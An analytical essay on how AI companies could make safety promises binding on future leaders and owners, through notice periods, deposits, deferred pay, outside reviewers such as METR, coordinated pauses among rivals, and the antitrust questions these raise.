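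These rules do not determine whether a model has reached the trigger, so the promise must name the reviewer as the one who decides. Directors also risk little by breaking the rules. Shareholders could sue directors who ignored the charter, but shareholders who want the sales have no reason to. The delay also binds a new chief executive or a buyer, although a buyer can give notice on the first day.

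A delay mainly gives staff, customers and regulators time to react. A twelve-month notice requirement would have kept Anthropic's promise to pause in force until February 2027, but its models might not have reached the trigger for a pause by then.

A company could most simply evade a notice clause by deleting it first, so the clause must also require notice of changes to itself. A company could also give notice every year so that it never has to wait long to weaken its commitments. To prevent this, the charter could cancel any notice the company does not act on within a month of the notice taking effect.

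Requiring a second body's approval can work faster. Suppose each body approves 80 per cent of justified changes and 50 per cent of unjustified ones. If they decide independently, both will approve 64 per cent of the justified changes and 25 per cent of the unjustified ones. If the same people sit on both, as they largely do at OpenAI, the second vote adds very little protection. Anthropic already requires both its board and its trust to approve certain risk reports.

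### Deposits and deferred pay

The company could also deposit money with a third party in 2027 and forfeit the deposit if it deploys the model without the reviewer's confirmation. Suppose the deposit is $6 billion and the model would earn $1 billion a month. Leaders who cared only about money would wait up to six months for the reviewer and then deploy. The size of the deposit therefore determines how long they will wait. As in the earlier example, the deposit should ideally equal the harm a breach would do to outsiders.

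A deposit is expensive even if nobody breaks the promise. If the money earns 4 per cent a year in the account and could earn the company 10 per cent elsewhere, holding $6 billion there for four years costs about $1.4 billion. A young company could start with a small deposit and add a share of its revenue each year.

A deposit works well across changes of leadership and ownership, because a buyer of the whole company acquires the deposit and loses it if the company breaks the agreement. Someone who buys only the model has nothing at stake, so the agreement should forbid such a sale unless the buyer posts an equal deposit. The reviewer should decide whether the company has broken the agreement but should never receive the money, since that would give the reviewer a reason not to confirm compliance.

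An AI company could ask to replace its deposit with a written assurance, which could weaken the scheme, as has happened in coal mining. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond that pays for restoring the land if they fail to do it, but some states let large companies offer their own guarantee instead of money. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. New owners of an AI company might also sue to recover the deposit, because American courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the other side's likely loss. A law requiring the deposit would avoid that problem.

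When a company forfeits a deposit, its owners bear the loss, and the executives who decide to deploy may barely notice it. Deferred pay would make those executives bear a loss too. The company could hold back part of each executive's shares until five years after they leave, and cancel those shares if it breaks its promise before then. An executive who retires in 2029 would then have a reason to choose a careful successor, but could not stop that successor from breaking the promise. The successor would risk losing shares only if their own contract had the same term, and a board that wants the model released could leave it out. A buyer of the company could also compensate executives for any shares they forfeit.

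Banks have both deferred executives' pay and taken it back. Wells Fargo's board took back a further $28 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, in 2017, six months after he left over a scandal about fake accounts. After the financial crisis, Britain made its most senior bankers wait about seven years for part of their bonuses, but regulators cut the wait to four years in 2025. No leading AI company is known to have tied deferred pay or a deposit to a safety promise.

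### Reviewers who can publish what they find

All of these devices work better if someone outside the company decides whether the trigger has been met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

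Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR may also disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

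METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. At present METR can only publish its opinion in such a dispute about a trigger, but under the 2027 promise the reviewer's view would decide it.

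*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to AI companies' staff. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges shows that METR has conflicts of interest but not that these have changed any of its findings, and the two critical reviews are some evidence that they haven't.

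Gyges gives less weight to another objection, that Anthropic can end the reviewer's access. This objection matters a great deal after a change of leader, because a new chief executive who disliked the reviewer could end the access at once. The company could make this harder by signing a multi-year contract, paying the whole fee in advance and letting the reviewer publish a final report if the company ends the arrangement early.

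Having the company pay the reviewer creates another weakness. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A company with several reviewers could also send a difficult question to the most lenient one, so the promise should name the reviewer or an independent party to choose one.

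Even an honest reviewer might be unable to confirm anything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. The 2027 promise is somewhat easier to check because it concerns one kind of misuse. A reviewer can hire biologists to try to get past the safeguards, though if they fail, others might still succeed.

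A law could make the reviewer much harder to remove. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a government able to block dangerous AI. In November, he included evaluators inside companies in his outline for federal legislation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

None of these devices stops a rival from selling a similar model while the company waits. A conditional promise addresses this by binding the company only if named competitors make the same promise.

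In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version called coordinated pausing. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. In one variant, a single auditor tests every developer's models, so no company decides whether its own model has failed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such a pause among the ways AI companies could cooperate, but no group of companies has adopted one.

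Turnover at any company that signs a mutual promise puts the promise at risk. If four companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their word until 2031, and one departure releases the rest, the promise has only a 66 per cent chance of surviving. It would be more likely to last if it stayed in force until two companies had left, or if each company posted a deposit that would go to the others if it broke the promise. But deposits would give companies a reason to accuse their rivals, so an outsider would have to judge whether a company had broken the promise.

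OpenAI made a different conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AI with human-level abilities before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This could require a greater sacrifice than a pause, because OpenAI might have to give up the race altogether. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival qualifies, so a new chief executive could avoid the obligation by finding fault with every rival's values. The charter also sets no penalty for breaking the promise. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause.

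### A simulation of voluntary pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulation to study when voluntary pledges work. Two developers race through about 100 rounds towards a very large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless one skips them and moves at speed s (1.5 in the main results). The faster developer takes the prize, and equally fast developers share it. A careless winner has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

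The prize is so large that it mostly determines the result. Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but at risk r they keep the prize only with probability 1 − r. They do better than a careful pair if s(1 − r) is more than 1, which is true when the risk is below 33 per cent. However, a careless developer who meets a careful one wins the whole prize instead of half. So when developers copy whoever is most successful, carelessness spreads if 3s(1 − r) is more than 1, which is true up to a risk of about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers race even though both would do better if both were careful.

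Han and colleagues then let the two developers pledge to be careful. The pledge counts only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also slows itself down. Developers who never pledged are not punished.

Where racing would leave both developers worse off, pledges backed by punishment generally reduced careless behaviour more than punishment alone did. They worked because successful pledgers were careful only with partners who had also pledged. They raced against everyone else, so refusing to pledge brought no advantage. Punishment had to slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. When it slowed both equally, some developers made pledges and broke them.

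Where the risk was below 33 per cent, most developers refused to pledge and raced. Han and colleagues count this as a good result, because punishing all careless behaviour would have slowed useful innovation. But the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, and leaves out the harm a disaster would do to outsiders. By that measure, a 30 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for speed, though few people would accept that risk from a biological weapon. If outsiders bear most of the harm, they need developers to be careful even at much lower risks, where few developers pledge voluntarily.

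The simulation also leaves out turnover. Each developer is either always careful or never careful during a race, so none makes a sincere pledge and later regrets it or hands it to a successor. The results support making promises conditional on rivals' conduct, but provide no evidence about whether such promises would last until 2031. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two developers, although breaches would probably be harder to detect and punish.

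### The antitrust dispute

A company acting alone can wait for a reviewer without raising an antitrust problem, but competitors that agree to wait together may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead quotes Anthropic's 2024 request that regulators explain what safety cooperation the law permits. In December of that year, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

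Amodei went further in his September essay, asking for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and that the next day its policy chief confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were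 taking a legal risk, which may discourage other executives from requesting one.

Critics suspect the companies want protection from competition. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Even a company with sincere fears can gain from a slowdown that keeps it in the lead.

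The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views from November. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that the law allows officials to weigh safety against competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' professional society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence.

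One expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That is a drawback for a promise that falls due in 2031, since a new administration could withdraw the guidance before then. A business review letter also does not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. A statutory exemption would give firmer protection, but the expert feared that technology would make it obsolete.

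The companies may need less antitrust protection than they think. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies could share test methods or hire the same reviewer without agreeing on release dates. A law requiring every developer to wait for a reviewer would have the same effect as a mutual promise to wait, without creating an agreement between competitors that could be challenged.

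### When keeping the promise would do harm

The best argument against binding future leaders is that the people who write a promise cannot know what keeping it will involve. Suppose a company promises in 2027 not to release any model that could help design a biological weapon until a reviewer confirms that certain safeguards are in place. In 2031 a new virus is spreading, and a model covered by the promise is also the fastest tool for designing a vaccine. The reviewer cannot confirm the safeguards because they do not fit this model. Keeping the promise could now lead to many deaths, and the leaders who want to break it would be right.

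A promise can also require a sacrifice at the wrong time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His company kept building throughout, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about timing is reasonable. A company that had used up its money and its staff's patience on an early pause might have been unable to pause later, when it would have been more useful.

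Leaders who want to sell a model can nearly always find a new fact that favours selling it. A good device lets them act on that fact only if they convince someone who gains nothing from the sale or accept a penalty.

| Device | What leaders with a good reason can do | What stops leaders with a bad reason | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period or two votes | Wait, which is no help in an emergency | Nothing, but outsiders have time to react | Governments |
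| Approval by two bodies | Persuade both, within days if necessary | Either body can refuse | Anthropic, for some decisions |
| Deposit | Deploy and lose the money | The loss, if the deposit is large enough | Mining companies |
| Deferred pay | Deploy and lose the pay, unless an independent panel excuses them | The loss, unless the board or a buyer makes it good | Banks |
| Outside reviewer | Ask the reviewer to accept a different safeguard | Bad publicity, or a refusal if the reviewer has a veto | Anthropic, without a veto |
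| Joint pause | Persuade the other companies | The others' reaction, unless they want to leave too | Nobody |

A deposit lets leaders act at once without anyone having to judge whether their reason is good. But they also have to pay when they are right, so they may hesitate to release the model for vaccine research.

The company could plan for that case by allowing an emergency release at no cost to itself. The reviewer and a second body would both have to agree, the model would go only to named users such as vaccine laboratories, and the permission would end after 90 days unless both bodies publicly renewed it. The company would also give away any profit from the release, so that its leaders had no financial reason to declare an emergency.
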